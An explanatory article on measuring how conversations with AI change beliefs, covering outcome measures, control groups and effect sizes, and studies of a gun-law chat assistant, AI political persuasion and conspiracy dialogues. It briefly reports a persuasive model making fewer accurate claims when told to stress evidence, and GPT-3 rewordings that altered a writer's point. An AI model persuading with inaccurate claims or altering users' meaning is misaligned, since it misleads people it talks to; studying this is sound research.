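# Measuring whether conversations with AI change people's beliefs

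## What can be measured after a conversation

Researchers study whether people think or act differently after a conversation involving an artificial intelligence (AI). The AI is nearly always a large language model, such as ChatGPT, which has learned from enormous amounts of text to write fluent replies. Hundreds of millions of people now talk with chatbots every week, some of them about politics (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). Campaigns reportedly use the same technology to exchange text messages with voters. Many researchers and developers worry that whoever controls the most persuasive systems could use them to sway public opinion. Some researchers also hope that AI could make political arguments between people less bitter.

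To find out whether either is happening, researchers have to measure more than one thing about the people who took part. A person can enjoy a chat without changing their view, or find it tiresome and still come away partly persuaded, perhaps without noticing.

### Two roles for an AI

In some experiments, two people talk and an AI chat assistant helps one of them write. In *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) built one for Americans who disagreed about gun laws. It offered one partner three rewordings of a message the partner had just typed, and the writer could send one of them, edit it or keep the original.

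In other experiments, the participant exchanges messages with an AI conversation partner, and no second human is involved. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments of this type, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a language model instructed to persuade them of a particular position on a political issue.

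The two roles give an AI very different ways to influence people. A conversation partner chooses the arguments, the facts and their order, while an assistant that softens the wording of a message leaves the argument to the human who wrote it. With a chat assistant, researchers can also question two people instead of one, the person who received the suggestions and the person who received the messages, and their answers may well differ. A conversation partner doesn't have to argue for anything, and in several persuasion experiments the comparison group also talks with an AI, but about a dull and harmless subject.

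### Five kinds of outcome

The simplest measure to collect afterwards is a conversation-quality rating, a participant's own judgement of how good, respectful or useful the conversation was. A typical question is "How would you rate the overall quality of this conversation?" Scholars of public deliberation often use "quality" differently, for something they assess from outside, for example by counting interruptions or grading the rigour of the arguments.

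Perceived understanding, a narrower measure, is how far a participant reports having felt heard and understood by the other party. A researcher might ask for agreement with the sentence "My partner heard and understood me." The answer doesn't show whether the partner could have restated the participant's position correctly. A remark such as "I can see you care a lot about this issue" may make a participant feel understood even if the partner understood very little. Researchers often combine this item with others in a broader quality score, as Argyle and colleagues did, while Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues kept it as one of seven separate ratings of the conversation partner. When the items are combined, readers can't tell from a rise in the total which of them rose.

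A researcher can also ask people whether they changed their minds. This measures self-reported change, a participant's own statement that a conversation did or did not alter their view. An example is "Did this conversation make you more or less supportive of stricter gun laws?" Pollsters often use questions of this form. Graham and Coppock (2021) collected examples in *Asking About Attitude Change*, including a 2017 Quinnipiac question on whether a large increase in the national debt would make respondents more or less likely to support a Republican tax plan. Such questions are hard to answer because respondents have no direct access to what they would have thought otherwise. As Graham and Coppock point out, respondents have to work that out, along with what they actually think, and then report the direction of the difference.

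An attitude outcome avoids the problem because the survey questions don't mention the conversation. Researchers ask about the view itself after the conversation and compare the answers with those of a control group. Argyle and colleagues used a standard survey question that asks whether gun laws should be more strict than they are today, should be less strict, or are about right. The persuasion experiments mostly use finer scales. Participants rate their agreement with several statements from 0 to 100, and researchers average the ratings. If someone's support for stricter laws weakens from strong to mild, their answer to the three-option question stays the same, but their score on the finer scale drops by perhaps 20 points.

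A policy attitude is an attitude toward a specific public policy, such as a gun law. People also have attitudes toward each other. Researchers who study divisive conversations care a good deal about one of these, democratic reciprocity, which is the willingness to respect political opponents and give their views a fair hearing. There is no reason to expect it to change along with a person's opinion of a policy.

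Behaviour is what the participant does. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had an AI talk to people about real British petitions and then asked them whether they would like to sign. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and press the button. In another experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. These are small acts, but they take more effort or money than ticking a box on a survey.

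Researchers can measure several of these outcomes in one session. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked the same people for their views and for ratings of their conversation partner. If two outcomes conflict, the researchers can then rule out the possibility that the conflict arose from questioning different people.

### Why there has to be a control group

All of this leaves open how anyone could know that the conversation was responsible for what people said or did afterwards. Social scientists usually set the problem out as Graham and Coppock do. Write Y(1) for the view that a person holds after the conversation and Y(0) for the view that the same person would have held at the same moment without it. The effect of the conversation on that person is

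Y(1) − Y(0).

No one ever sees both terms. A person either had the conversation or did not.

Random assignment gets around this for groups, though not for individuals. A computer randomly assigns people either to have the conversation under study (the treated group) or not to have it (the control group). Because assignment doesn't depend on age, party, stubbornness or mood, with enough people the two groups are alike on average in all of these, and in traits nobody thought to ask about. The control group's average outcome then stands in for the missing Y(0), and the treatment effect is the treated group's average outcome minus the control group's.

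People in the control group normally hold a control conversation, which is comparable but lacks the feature being tested. In the petition experiments, they chatted with an AI about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners, so that both groups spent time typing to a machine. In an experiment on a chat assistant, the natural control is the same political argument without the assistant. Researchers can measure the effect of the whole persuasive conversation by comparing it with a chat about recycling, while comparing an assisted argument with an unassisted one isolates the effect of the assistant from any change in belief caused by arguing about politics.

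A control group shows how much opinion would have changed without the AI's argument. Suppose researchers ask people how far they agree, from 0 to 100, that their city should close its centre to cars. An AI then argues against the closure with the treated group, whose average falls from 60 to 54. The control group's average falls from 60 to 58 after a chat about recycling. Without the control group, a researcher would conclude that the AI had moved opinion by 6 points. But 2 points of that change would have happened without the AI's argument, so the treatment effect is 4 points.

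The control group's average can change even though nobody argued with its members. One cause is regression to the mean, which Francis Galton noticed over a century ago when he found that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* describes the two conditions it requires: random error in the measurement, and a group whose starting scores are far from the average. Suppose the average agreement across the whole city is 50, and the researchers invited only residents who leaned in favour of closing the centre, with an average of 60. Some of those people really are at 60 or above. Others are usually nearer the middle but answered high that day because of a near miss with a van that morning or a careless click, and they tend to give lower answers when asked again.

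The size of the slip follows from how well people's first answers predict their second ones when nothing happens in between. If the spread of answers is the same both times and the correlation between them is r, then

expected second score = city average + r × (first score − city average).

With r at 0.8, the expected second score is 50 + 0.8 × (60 − 50), or 58. The control group's entire 2-point fall can therefore appear without anyone changing their mind. Persuasion researchers need to be especially careful because they are often most interested in people who start out opposed to the AI's position, and selecting people by their starting answer produces this effect.

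A control group's answers can also change for other reasons. *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* lists outside events and slow trends among the weaknesses of a simple before-and-after study. In the invented city, a bad week of traffic news would be such an event. Being questioned may also have an effect. In trials of brief advice on alcohol, people in the control groups commonly cut down their drinking, which led some researchers to suspect that the questions were the cause. McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014), in *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption*, followed 967 people in New Zealand for six months and found that higher scores on a drinking questionnaire at the start went with larger falls later, which is the pattern that regression to the mean produces. A researcher with a proper control group does not need to know which of these causes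 was responsible, as long as the causes affect both groups in the same way.

A second treated group can't replace an untreated control group. Kypri (2020), in *Interpretation of within-group change in randomised trials*, discusses a trial that compared two styles of counselling on an alcohol helpline, and points out that similar improvement in both groups does not show that both treatments worked. Likewise, if one group talks with an AI and another with a human, and both groups' ratings fall from 60 to 54, researchers can conclude that the two partners did about equally well, but not whether either was persuasive.

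### Reading the size of an effect

Researchers usually give effects in percentage points, but the unit means different things in different experiments. In the *Levers* experiments it means points on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement, as in the invented example. In the petition experiments it means a share of participants, so an effect of 19.7 percentage points on signing is roughly 20 extra signatures per 100 participants. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, one percentage point is one penny of the £1 bonus, averaged over all participants. A 5-point shift in agreement and a 5-point rise in signing are therefore not the same amount of influence, and neither can be converted into the other.

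Percentage points also differ from percentages. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, moved opinion 2.94 percentage points further than a written message from the same model, which made the conversation 41 percent more persuasive. Both figures describe the same result, but the larger one will usually appear in headlines.

Some researchers convert effects into standard deviations, often written as d. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread around their average, and dividing effects by it makes results from different scales easier to compare. If the answers in the car example have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 4-point effect is a d of 0.2. Hackenburg and colleagues used this unit in the petition experiments, where participants gave their views on seven-point scales, and found that the AI raised support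 for the petitions by 0.15 standard deviations. However, d also depends on how much people's answers vary. Among people who mostly agree with one another, with a standard deviation of only 10, the same 4-point effect would be a d of 0.4.

All of these figures are also averages, so an effect of 4 points could mean that everyone moved by 4 points, or that one person in ten moved by 40 and the rest did not move.

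They are also estimates, because a different draw of participants would have given a somewhat different number. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. If they repeated the experiment many times and calculated a 95 percent interval each time, 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true effect. For a difference between two groups of equal size n with standard deviation s, the interval is approximately the estimate ± 1.96 × s × √(2/n). With 500 people in each group, the interval around the invented 4-point effect goes from 1.5 to 6.5. With 100 in each, it goes from −1.5 to 9.5, so the researchers have a null result: they can't distinguish the effect from zero, even though the AI was just as persuasive.

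The wider the uncertainty interval, the less a null result establishes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared an AI limited to human typing speed and message length with champion debaters who had received extra coaching. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6. That excludes a large advantage for either side but not a one-point advantage. To claim that an effect is too small to matter, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect falls within limits they set beforehand.

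Argyle and colleagues consider a conversation better if people feel better understood by the person they are talking with, whether or not anyone changes their mind. Researchers who study persuasion have mostly judged conversations by comparing people's measured views with those of a control group. Others measure what people do afterwards. After the petition experiments, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues warned that attitude measures alone could give a misleading picture of an AI's influence.

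## The case for asking whether people felt understood

Even a well-run conversation between political opponents rarely settles their disagreement, so its value depends on what else came of it. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) argue for judging such conversations by whether participants felt understood and respected. Their paper is the journal version of Argyle and colleagues' preprint about the experiment on gun laws.

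### Why being heard might be enough

The simplest argument is that being heard is valuable in itself. Nearly half of social media users report seeing mean or cruel behaviour online, and many people avoid political discussion there altogether. If two opponents feel they got a fair hearing in a conversation about guns, they have gained something, even if neither changes their mind about background checks. Argyle and colleagues call a better conversation a social good, and Ethan Busby, one of the team, told the science magazine Nautilus that a better experience is "something valuable in and of itself".

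The benefit may also reach people outside the chat. Argyle and colleagues take the idea of democratic reciprocity from the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson. Even its most demanding form, which includes staying open to persuasion or compromise, doesn't require agreement. A supporter of a ban on assault-style weapons can think her opponent is completely wrong and still accept that he has reasons and is entitled to argue for them. Argyle and colleagues expect people who see their opponents this way to be more willing to accept democratic institutions as a fair way to resolve conflicts, but their experiment didn't test this.

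Argyle and colleagues also have a reason not to want an assistant to shift policy attitudes, because whoever ran it would be choosing the direction for everyone who used it. They write that their use of AI "does not seek to change participants' minds", and they offer it as a model for using AI without pushing a political agenda. A gun owner and a gun-control campaigner are unlikely to agree on which way public opinion should move, but both would like the other to listen, so both could accept perceived understanding as a goal.

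Asking people whether they felt heard is also practical, because they are better placed than anyone else to report their own experience. They don't have to work out what they would otherwise have thought, as they do when a researcher asks whether a conversation changed their views.

### The gun-law experiment

Mediators and dialogue groups teach people how to make an opponent feel heard, but they need trained staff and reach only a tiny fraction of the people arguing on any given day. In October 2022, Argyle and colleagues tested whether software could prompt the same habits during an argument, in an experiment with 1,574 Americans recruited through a survey company.

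The researchers paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who thought the laws were about right or should be less strict. For each pair, a computer then gave the assistant to the supporter of stricter laws, to the other person or to neither, with equal probability. This gave 521 assisted people, 523 partners of assisted people and 530 people in control conversations.

Before the chat, each person wrote a short explanation of their position, and these two statements opened the conversation. In every other turn, the assistant intercepted the first message of more than four words that the assisted person tried to send. It sent the message and the recent conversation to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model released before ChatGPT, which produced the three alternatives that the person could choose from. One began by restating the partner's point, another acknowledged the partner's view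 as legitimate, and the third made the message more polite.

In one example from the preprint, the blunt message was "Not true. We still check backgrounds", and the polite alternative was "Actually, I think that our background checks are pretty thorough." The researchers had instructed GPT-3 to keep the intent of the original and add no information, but it didn't always do so. One writer claimed that mentally unstable people are usually stable enough to get a gun. The validating alternative had the writer agree that mentally unstable people should not have guns, and then applied the original claim to mentally stable people.

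To check whether the assistant had changed only the tone, Argyle and colleagues sorted the messages into topics, such as self-defence or school safety. The rewordings covered the same topics as the originals in about the same proportions. This is good evidence that the assistant didn't change the subject, but the test wouldn't detect a rewording that stayed on a topic such as mental health and reversed the writer's point.

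People who were offered suggestions accepted 1,798 of 2,742, or about two thirds. Of the accepted suggestions, 40 percent were polite versions, 30 percent were restatements and 30 percent were validations. Hardly anyone edited a suggestion. The journal version also reports that rewordings replaced 899 original messages, exactly half of 1,798, so the larger totals may count each suggestion once for each person in the chat. This would not change the two-thirds share.

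The accepted rewordings contained more hedging, positive emotion, agreement and acknowledgement than the messages they replaced. The effect may also have spread to messages that GPT-3 had not reworded. In the preprint, after the first suggestion, the other messages in assisted chats scored lower for toxicity and profanity on an automatic rating tool.

### The questions about quality and reciprocity

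After the chat, participants filled in a second survey. In the journal version, the conversation-quality rating combines five items about how understood people felt and how respectful the conversation was. One item is a statement that the participant felt heard and understood by their partner.

The preprint used a longer index of seven items. Participants graded the conversation from A to F and said how far they agreed that:

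- it was a stressful experience (scored in reverse)
- they felt heard and understood by their partner
- they treated their partner with respect
- their partner was disrespectful to them (scored in reverse)
- they were able to communicate their values and beliefs
- they were able to change their partner's views or attitudes.

The last item, changing the partner's views, had little influence on what the index measured, although it looks out of place in a measure that is supposed to have nothing to do with persuasion. Argyle and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which estimates how closely each item follows whatever the items have in common, with 1 as a perfect match. Feeling heard scored 0.85, the highest of the seven, and changing the partner's views scored 0.34, the lowest. The combined rating therefore largely measured perceived understanding and the overall grade, which scored 0.75.

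The reciprocity questions were about people in general who disagree with the participant on gun regulation, and didn't mention the chat partner. The preprint lists four statements, which cover whether the participant finds it hard to see things from these people's point of view, thinks it important to imagine how things look to them, accepts that they have good reasons for how they vote, and respects their opinions. There, the researchers combined the four with the gap between how warmly participants felt toward people on their own side and people on the other, and called the result divisiveness. The journal version has a four-question index of democratic reciprocity, which appears to be the same set without the warmth gap.

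The questions are about opponents in general, so a higher score means that the goodwill extended beyond one pleasant stranger. But the answers are still statements of intent, and someone can agree that it is important to imagine how things look to gun owners and then lose patience with the next one they meet.

### Different results for the two people in the chat

In chats long enough for at least one suggestion, partners of assisted people rated the quality of the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in control conversations did, and their democratic reciprocity was about 2.5 points higher. In chats long enough for all four suggestions, partners' reciprocity was about 6 points higher.

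The people who used the assistant did not rate their conversations higher than the control group did. Argyle and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the suggestions were meant to make the other person feel understood, and that person wasn't prompted to do the same in return. Busby said in Nautilus that both people in the assisted chats "felt like the experience was better", which goes beyond the results.

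However, assisted people scored higher on democratic reciprocity than the control group, and the researchers couldn't distinguish their gain from their partners'. Sending a respectful sentence may make the sender feel more respectful, or partners may have answered more kindly. The experiment was not designed to test these explanations. The result counts against using the quality rating as a stand-in for reciprocity, because assisted people's reciprocity rose but their rating did not.

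The table shows the averages behind these comparisons on a scale from 0 to 100. They come from the preprint, which uses its own longer indices. For the control group, the number of suggestions is what a chat of the same length with an assistant would have produced.

| Measure | Group | Everyone assigned | One or more suggestions | Four or more suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation quality (seven items) | Control | 71 | 72 | 77 |
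| | Assisted person | 71 | 73 | 78 |
| | Partner | 73 | 76 | 80 |
| Felt heard and understood (one item) | Control | 64 | 66 | 74 |
| | Assisted person | 64 | 67 | 74 |
| | Partner | 68 | 72 | 80 |
| Divisiveness (lower is better) | Control | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| | Assisted person | 31 | 30 | 28 |
| | Partner | 30 | 28 | 25 |

The item on feeling heard moved more than the index as a whole, by about 6 points for partners who had at least one reworded message on offer. Other items barely changed; for example, partners found the conversation exactly as stressful as the control group did. A researcher who reported only the index would have understated the effect on perceived understanding, which the assistant was built to improve.

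### Who stayed in the chat

Argyle and colleagues planned for every assisted person to receive four suggestions, but many chats ended early because someone left or lost their connection. Only 698 participants, or 44 percent, were in a chat that reached its full length. Nearly all the others still completed the second survey, so they had to decide how to count people who had received only part of the treatment, or none.

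One option is to compare everyone as originally assigned, however short the chat. Random assignment fully protects this comparison, but including people whose partner left before the assistant had done anything dilutes the effect. In the preprint, partners compared this way rated quality 2 points higher than the control group did, a statistically significant difference. Their divisiveness score was also 2 points better, but that difference was not statistically significant.

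The headline figures come from a second method, which compares assisted and control chats of the same length. For example, it compares partners in chats with at least two suggestions to control participants whose chats would have produced at least two. This works only if the assistant has no effect on who stays in the conversation. If some irritable people stayed because of the reworded messages but would have left an ordinary argument, the long assisted chats would contain more irritable people than the long control chats, and the comparison would understate the benefit. If the suggestions made irritable people more likely to leave, the comparison would overstate it.

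The assumption matters because, even without an assistant, the people in longer chats were different or had a different experience. In the table, the control group's quality rating rises from 71 among everyone to 77 in full-length chats. That 6-point difference is larger than the assistant's effect, so a modest change in who stayed could produce or hide an effect of the size attributed to the assistant.

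Argyle and colleagues tested the assumption in two ways. First, they found that assignment to the assistant did not predict how long a chat lasted. Almost equal numbers reached full length in each group (233 control participants, 233 assisted people and 232 partners). Second, they found no sign that the assisted and control groups grew less alike in age, party, education and similar traits as the chats got longer. These checks are sensible and the assumption looks reasonable, but they can't rule out unmeasured differences, such as in patience. The numbers would also be nearly equal if the assistant led some people to stay and as many others to leave.

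The preprint also has a more cautious estimate, which doesn't need the assumption. In its simplest form, it takes the effect across everyone assigned and scales it up by the share of people who received the treatment:

effect among those treated = effect among everyone assigned ÷ share treated.

This assumes the assistant had no effect on people who received none of its help. About 85 percent of partners were in a chat with at least one suggestion, and 44 percent were in one with four or more. A 2-point effect across everyone becomes 2 ÷ 0.85, or about 2.4 points, if one suggestion counts as treatment, and 2 ÷ 0.44, or about 4.5 points, if treatment requires at least four. The second figure is too high because it attributes any benefit from the shorter chats to the full-length ones. After adjusting for party, education and other characteristics, the researchers estimated effects of 3 and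 5 points for quality. Their estimates for divisiveness were 2 and 5 points, and these narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence that partners felt better understood is fairly solid because the result holds under every method. The evidence on reciprocity is weaker because the 6-point gain applies to people who were willing to finish a conversation about guns with someone who disagreed with them. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how the assistant would have affected those who left.

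Nearly three months later, 80 percent of the participants answered the same questions again, and the researchers found no evidence that the effects had persisted. They had expected this from a single short chat, and they cite other research suggesting that lasting effects need repeated contact. An assistant built into an everyday messaging app would provide that contact, but nobody in this experiment had more than one conversation with an assistant.

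### Why the researchers welcomed unchanged policy views

Before collecting data, Argyle and colleagues predicted that the assistant would not affect policy attitudes. They tested this by asking participants the same questions before and after the chat. The questions covered specific gun policies, including bans on assault-style weapons and high-capacity magazines, permits for concealed weapons, and red flag laws, which let the police temporarily take guns from people who may be dangerous.

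In the preprint, the researchers measured how far each person's combined score moved in either direction, because every pair had one person on each side and they saw no reason to expect a general shift toward stricter or looser laws. On a scale where 0 is no change and 100 is a complete reversal, people in control conversations moved by an average of 9 points, while assisted people and their partners both averaged 8. The conversations may have changed some views a little, but the researchers found no evidence that the assistant added to the change.

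They call this result "reassuring". In their view, the assistant made conversations better and opponents more respectful "without manipulating respondents to hold any particular perspective". They also stress that participants stayed in control, since nobody had to accept a suggestion, and they compare the assistant to a human moderator who can step in before a message goes out. On this reading, the null result on policy is part of the success. How much a null result can support that reading depends on what the policy measure could detect.

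### Feeling heard by a machine

If feeling heard is good in itself, it might not matter who does the hearing. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, tested this by separating who wrote a message from who the recipient thought wrote it. Participants received a reply written by either a person or an AI. The researchers told them it came from one or the other, which was sometimes untrue (Labroots, 2024).

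The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions. But people felt less heard when they believed a reply had come from an AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises what appears to be the same experiment, and reports that people felt equally heard by the AI and by the humans when the replies were accurately labelled.

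The penalty for the label probably comes from people's beliefs about AI. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note that people see AI as unable to feel or to care about a relationship, and that these abilities make support from another person effective. They also describe the research on whether AI can provide such support as conflicting, so Yin and colleagues' result shouldn't be treated as settled.

For a chat assistant, it is more useful to ask how people react when they know that a human and an AI wrote something together. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* describes an experiment in which 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. Compared with the human label, the AI label lowered ratings of the advice's empathy by 0.27 standard deviations, and the joint label lowered them by 0.26.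 Readers seem to have given no credit for the human's contribution.

Suspicion that AI was involved may have a similar effect, even without a label. According to *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants in another experiment read replies that were all written by AI, and rated those labeled as human more empathetic. The more they suspected that an AI had edited a "human" reply, the less empathetic they found it. This last result is only a correlation, and people may instead have suspected AI because they found the reply less empathetic.

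Participants in the gun-law experiment read in the consent form that some of them might receive suggestions about their messages, but neither the form nor the tutorial mentioned AI. Partners who read "I can see you care a lot about this issue" had no particular reason to think anyone but their opponent had come up with it, and their 4-point gain may depend on that. The labelling experiments suggest that partners would feel less understood than they did in 2022 if a messaging app had to mark reworded messages as AI-assisted, though nobody tested this with the gun-law assistant.

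This also exposes a disagreement about what the rating is for. If the feeling is what matters, an AI reply succeeds when it makes a lonely person feel heard. Growing loneliness was a large part of the motivation for Yin and her co-authors, according to USC, where they did the research. But if being heard requires someone to have listened, the rating can rise without people being heard any more than before. This objection applies less to an AI that helps someone write messages than to an AI conversation partner, because a human reads the other person's message and chooses what to send. That human can still accept the AI's restatement of their opponent's argument after barely reading the argument, though.

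### Goodwill and opinion in later experiments

Other researchers have tested AI assistants in supportive conversations rather than arguments about guns. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes a randomised trial in which people received AI suggestions while replying to someone who needed emotional support. The suggestions increased the empathy they expressed, especially among those who had found this difficult at the start. The trial measured empathy in the helpers' replies, which leaves open whether the recipients felt any better understood.

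Several newer political experiments have people talk with an AI and measure both goodwill and opinion. Across two experiments, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 American adults chat with one of three versions of a bot. The first argued firmly and directly against the participant on topics such as gun regulation and aid to Ukraine. The second also argued back, but it showed more acceptance of other views and asked questions. The third, the control, chatted about something unrelated to politics.

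People who received counterarguments ended up with less extreme views than the control group. When the bot was also accepting and asked questions, they felt warmer toward people who disagreed with them. The respectful manner that Argyle and colleagues gave their assistant seems to improve goodwill even when it comes from a bot, and here opinions changed as well. But this bot argued its own side, while the gun-law assistant reworded someone else's argument, so the result doesn't show that the assistant changed views too.

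*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes a two-wave experiment that began in September 2025. American participants chose a political issue that mattered to them, wrote down their position, and discussed it with a chatbot for up to four exchanges. The researchers tested what happens when the bot defies expectations, either by speaking for the participant's own side and disagreeing, or by speaking for the other side and agreeing. They measured dislike of the other party, how far apart people believed the parties to be, and participants' own positions. They also asked how satisfied people were with the discussion, how good they thought it was, and whether they would talk to members of the group the bot spoke for again. Willingness to talk again is closer to democratic reciprocity in practice than agreement with a statement about respecting opponents,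 though participants were still predicting what they would do.

Argyle et al. (2025) found roughly the opposite of the gun-law result. The study tested four kinds of persuasive AI message, including some that the AI tailored to the recipient and some that were interactive. All four changed policy attitudes compared with a control group, and they shifted support toward candidates who shared the position the AI had argued for. Their effects on democratic reciprocity were weaker and inconsistent, so moving people closer to the other side's position did not reliably make them more respectful of the people who hold it. If the researchers in either experiment had measured only one of the two outcomes, they could easily have concluded that the AI made little difference.

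## The case for measuring views and actions directly

When a campaign uses a chatbot to win votes, its effect on voters matters more than whether they enjoyed the chat. Researchers who worry about this kind of influence therefore measure what people think about the policy or claim in question. Some have come to doubt that measuring views is enough, so they also record what people sign and donate to.

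### Influence as a difference between groups

In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measure influence only as the difference in average opinion from the control group. How people felt about the AI and whether they noticed a change in themselves don't affect the result. A voter who found the chatbot irritating counts the same as one who found it charming if both end up 10 points closer to its position.

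Each participant first rated three statements about one political issue, drawn from a politically balanced set of 707, and explained their view in writing. The AI then argued for a position on that issue, for nine minutes on average, and the participant rated the same statements again. Much of the variation in the final ratings comes from views people already held, so adjusting for the first ratings makes the estimated effect more precise.

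The assigned position also gives every change a direction, either towards the AI's argument or away from it, which the gun-law chats lacked.

The measure can be used to compare forms of persuasion. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's conversations moved opinion 2.94 points, or 41 percent, more than its messages did. With GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52 percent. These percentages imply that the messages moved opinion by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. The researchers compared the two treated groups directly, without the control group, because they wanted to know which format worked better.

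Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used the same measure to compare versions of the AI, which participants could not have done themselves because each met only one version on a given issue. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

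Another instruction in the *Levers* experiments was based on deep canvassing, in which campaigners draw out a person's views and listen before arguing. It was less persuasive than the plain instruction. Of all the approaches tested, it most resembles the habits that the gun-law assistant encouraged, so an approach that helps people feel heard may do little to change their opinions.

A measure of attitudes doesn't show whether people changed their minds for good reasons. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its factual claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. A 10-point shift is the same on the scale whether the claims behind it were true or false. The measure can establish that influence happened, but determining whether it was education or manipulation requires reading the conversations.

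### Could people just be going along with it?

People who have spent nine minutes hearing the case for an immigration policy can guess which answer is expected of them, and some may give it to please the researchers or the AI. Psychologists call this a demand effect. A control group gives little protection against it, because people who chatted about an unrelated topic, such as recycling, got no hint about how to answer a question on immigration.

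One check is to ask people for their views again much later, when they have less reason to be polite. In the first *Levers* experiment, between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained a month after people talked with GPT-4o.

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues questioned 2,782 people who had talked with an AI or a human persuader five to ten months earlier. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. They argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as inattention or as people saying what researchers wanted to hear.

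That argument is good for the 1.9 points but weaker for the other 11, because the results would look the same whether politeness or a real change of mind had worn off. The follow-up also wasn't part of the registered plan. It supports the view that some of the immediate effect is real but doesn't show how much.

### What happens with firmly held beliefs

People's opinions on policies they rarely think about may be easy to change. Conspiracy theories are a harder case, since many psychologists had assumed that believers hold on to them for emotional or social reasons and pay little attention to evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect was still there two months later.

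Such a large effect on stubborn beliefs could mean that the measurement was flawed. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested their own method for this problem in two experiments with 2,193 American adults.

Unusually, participants choose the theory themselves, so the researchers can't write the survey question in advance. Each person describes a conspiracy theory they find credible and then sets out the evidence that convinced them. A language model condenses this into a single sentence. The participant rates their confidence that the sentence is true, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), has three rounds of conversation with the AI, and rates the same sentence again.

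The second experiment had a control group, whose members talked with an AI about firefighters, their experiences with the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. Average belief fell by 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9, among 336 people who discussed their theory with GPT-5.2, and by 1.4 points among the 203 people in the control group.

The researchers kept only people who rated their theory at 50 or above, so they needed a control group to account for regression to the mean. Ratings in that group fell by only 1.4 points, so regression to the mean was small. After adjustment for people's starting beliefs, the treatment effect was 13.1 points (95 percent interval 9.7 to 16.5).

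The control group also helps show what the average shift meant for individuals. Of the people who began above the midpoint and discussed their theory, 23 percent ended below it, meaning they now thought the theory more likely false than true, compared with 1.5 percent in the control group. Most believers still leaned towards their theory after discussing it, though usually with less confidence.

### Two checks on the question itself

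In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues tested two ways the rating could have been misleading. The 1,290 participants each talked with GPT-4 under one of eight sets of conditions. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points.

Their first concern was that people rated their belief just after writing out their evidence for it. Doing so might make someone briefly more certain, or less certain if they noticed how weak the evidence was. Either effect would distort the starting score and any change measured from it. So in one version of the experiment, people gave their first rating before writing out their evidence. Their starting belief was 82.5, about the same as in the standard version, and it fell by 10.3 points.

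The other concern was that the sentence participants rated might include their evidence as well as their belief. If it read, "The moon landing was staged, as the waving flag proves," the AI could explain that a rod along the top edge held the flag out. The participant might then lower their rating because the flag claim is wrong, while remaining just as sure that the landing was staged. To rule this out, the researchers told the summarising model to leave out the participant's specific evidence, so people rated only the broader claim. Belief in these shorter claims still fell by 13.3 points.

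The second check is more convincing. If people had only been conceding details, the fall should have shrunk once the details were removed. Instead, it was 2.3 points larger after adjustment, and the interval for that difference ran from 1.6 points smaller to 6.1 points larger. The timing check is less conclusive because its interval includes a fall up to 4.9 points smaller than the standard one, a difference of nearly half the effect. Costello and colleagues say they could reliably detect only large differences between versions, of about 6 or 7 points.

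### Disclosing the aim, and taking away the facts

Other versions of the experiment changed what people knew about the AI or what the AI could say. Participants normally read that the conversation was about how humans and AI discuss complicated topics. In one version, they also read that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was untrue. Belief fell by 9.1 points in that version and 10.9 in the standard one, a difference the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance.

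So people can change their minds even when they know the AI's aim. But the same instructions later described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental", which softened the disclosure. Someone who knew that a campaign had paid for the chatbot might well react differently.

Only one change clearly weakened the effect. In the No Facts version, the researchers told the AI to persuade people without using evidence, reasoning or alternative explanations, while still taking the clear position that the theory was false. Belief fell by just 3.8 points. Some of that drop may be ordinary drift, as in the second experiment's control group, but the first experiment had no control group to measure it.

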